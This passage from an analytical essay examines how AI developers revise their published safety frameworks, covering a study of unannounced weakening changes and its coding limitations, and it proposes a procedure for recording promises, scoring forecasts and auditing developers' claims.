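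Developers did not clearly announce 70 per cent of the changes that weakened their rules, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened them. Zhu thinks this fits a theory in which organisations display their formal rules to outsiders and say less about departures from them. But he does not infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new measures they have introduced. He also does not match the revisions with incidents or rivals' releases, so his figures cannot show whether the developers were learning or drifting.

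The percentages are also less certain than they look. Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first round of coding using a rulebook Zhu had written. Zhu alone settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the data independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty changes, they often disagreed with him about what counted as clearly announced, and their agreement with him fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates on this sample were still similar to his, at 52 and 55 per cent against 58. The rate also falls from 64 to 49 per cent when counted by section instead of by commitment. Without a comparable study of, say, airline or refinery safety manuals, nobody can tell whether 64 per cent is unusually high.

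The results also show how hindsight could mislead. Nine of the twelve revisions weakened more existing commitments than they strengthened. If one of these companies had a disaster, an investigator with the old versions of its framework would almost certainly find a weakened commitment that seemed to foreshadow it. But as in the invented example of 200 firms, a sign that appears nearly everywhere does little to identify the dangerous company.

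### A fairer procedure

Someone who wants to judge developers by their lapses should settle the list of promises in advance. They should save the exact text and date of each one, because a reader who checks only the current version will miss unannounced changes. Zhu's archive would be a good start. They should also mark now which promises would be expensive to keep. Otherwise people will decide that a promise was important after learning that the company broke it.

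The list should also record the promises that developers keep, which critics rarely collect. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the outsiders the company pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. This is the company's own assessment, but the list should still include it.

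Many promises will need a category between kept and broken. In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI followed. Amodei says Anthropic's evaluators have started work. According to thezvi, neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. Whoever keeps the list should decide beforehand what counts as full access.

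Predictions should be written down with dates and probabilities. Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). People who think its February revision revealed its character can say now how likely it is to meet that date, and whether it will start pretraining in January with its security work unfinished. A standard way to score such forecasts is:

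Score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a company a 30 per cent chance of keeping a promise scores 0.49 if it does and 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

This would allow a direct test of the foreshadowing claim. One group of forecasters would see each developer's record of small lapses, and another would see only general information, such as its size, its finances and what its rivals were doing. If the first group did not score better over several dozen predictions, the lapses were not much help in forecasting. Very costly decisions are rare, so most of the predictions would have to be about moderately costly ones, such as whether a company delays a product by a month to finish its tests.

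Comparing developers is harder, because they promise different things and disclose different amounts. All developers should be asked the same questions about the same period, and a company that has promised almost nothing should get no credit for keeping its promises. Outside auditors could make the answers more comparable. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims against the developers' own policies. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, though the top two levels are not yet feasible. A clean result at the lowest level should therefore count for less than one at the next level up.

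Several people should also rate the seriousness of each lapse when it comes to light, before it has any consequences. Events in July have already made this impossible for some of the AI developers' earlier lapses, but it is still possible for most.
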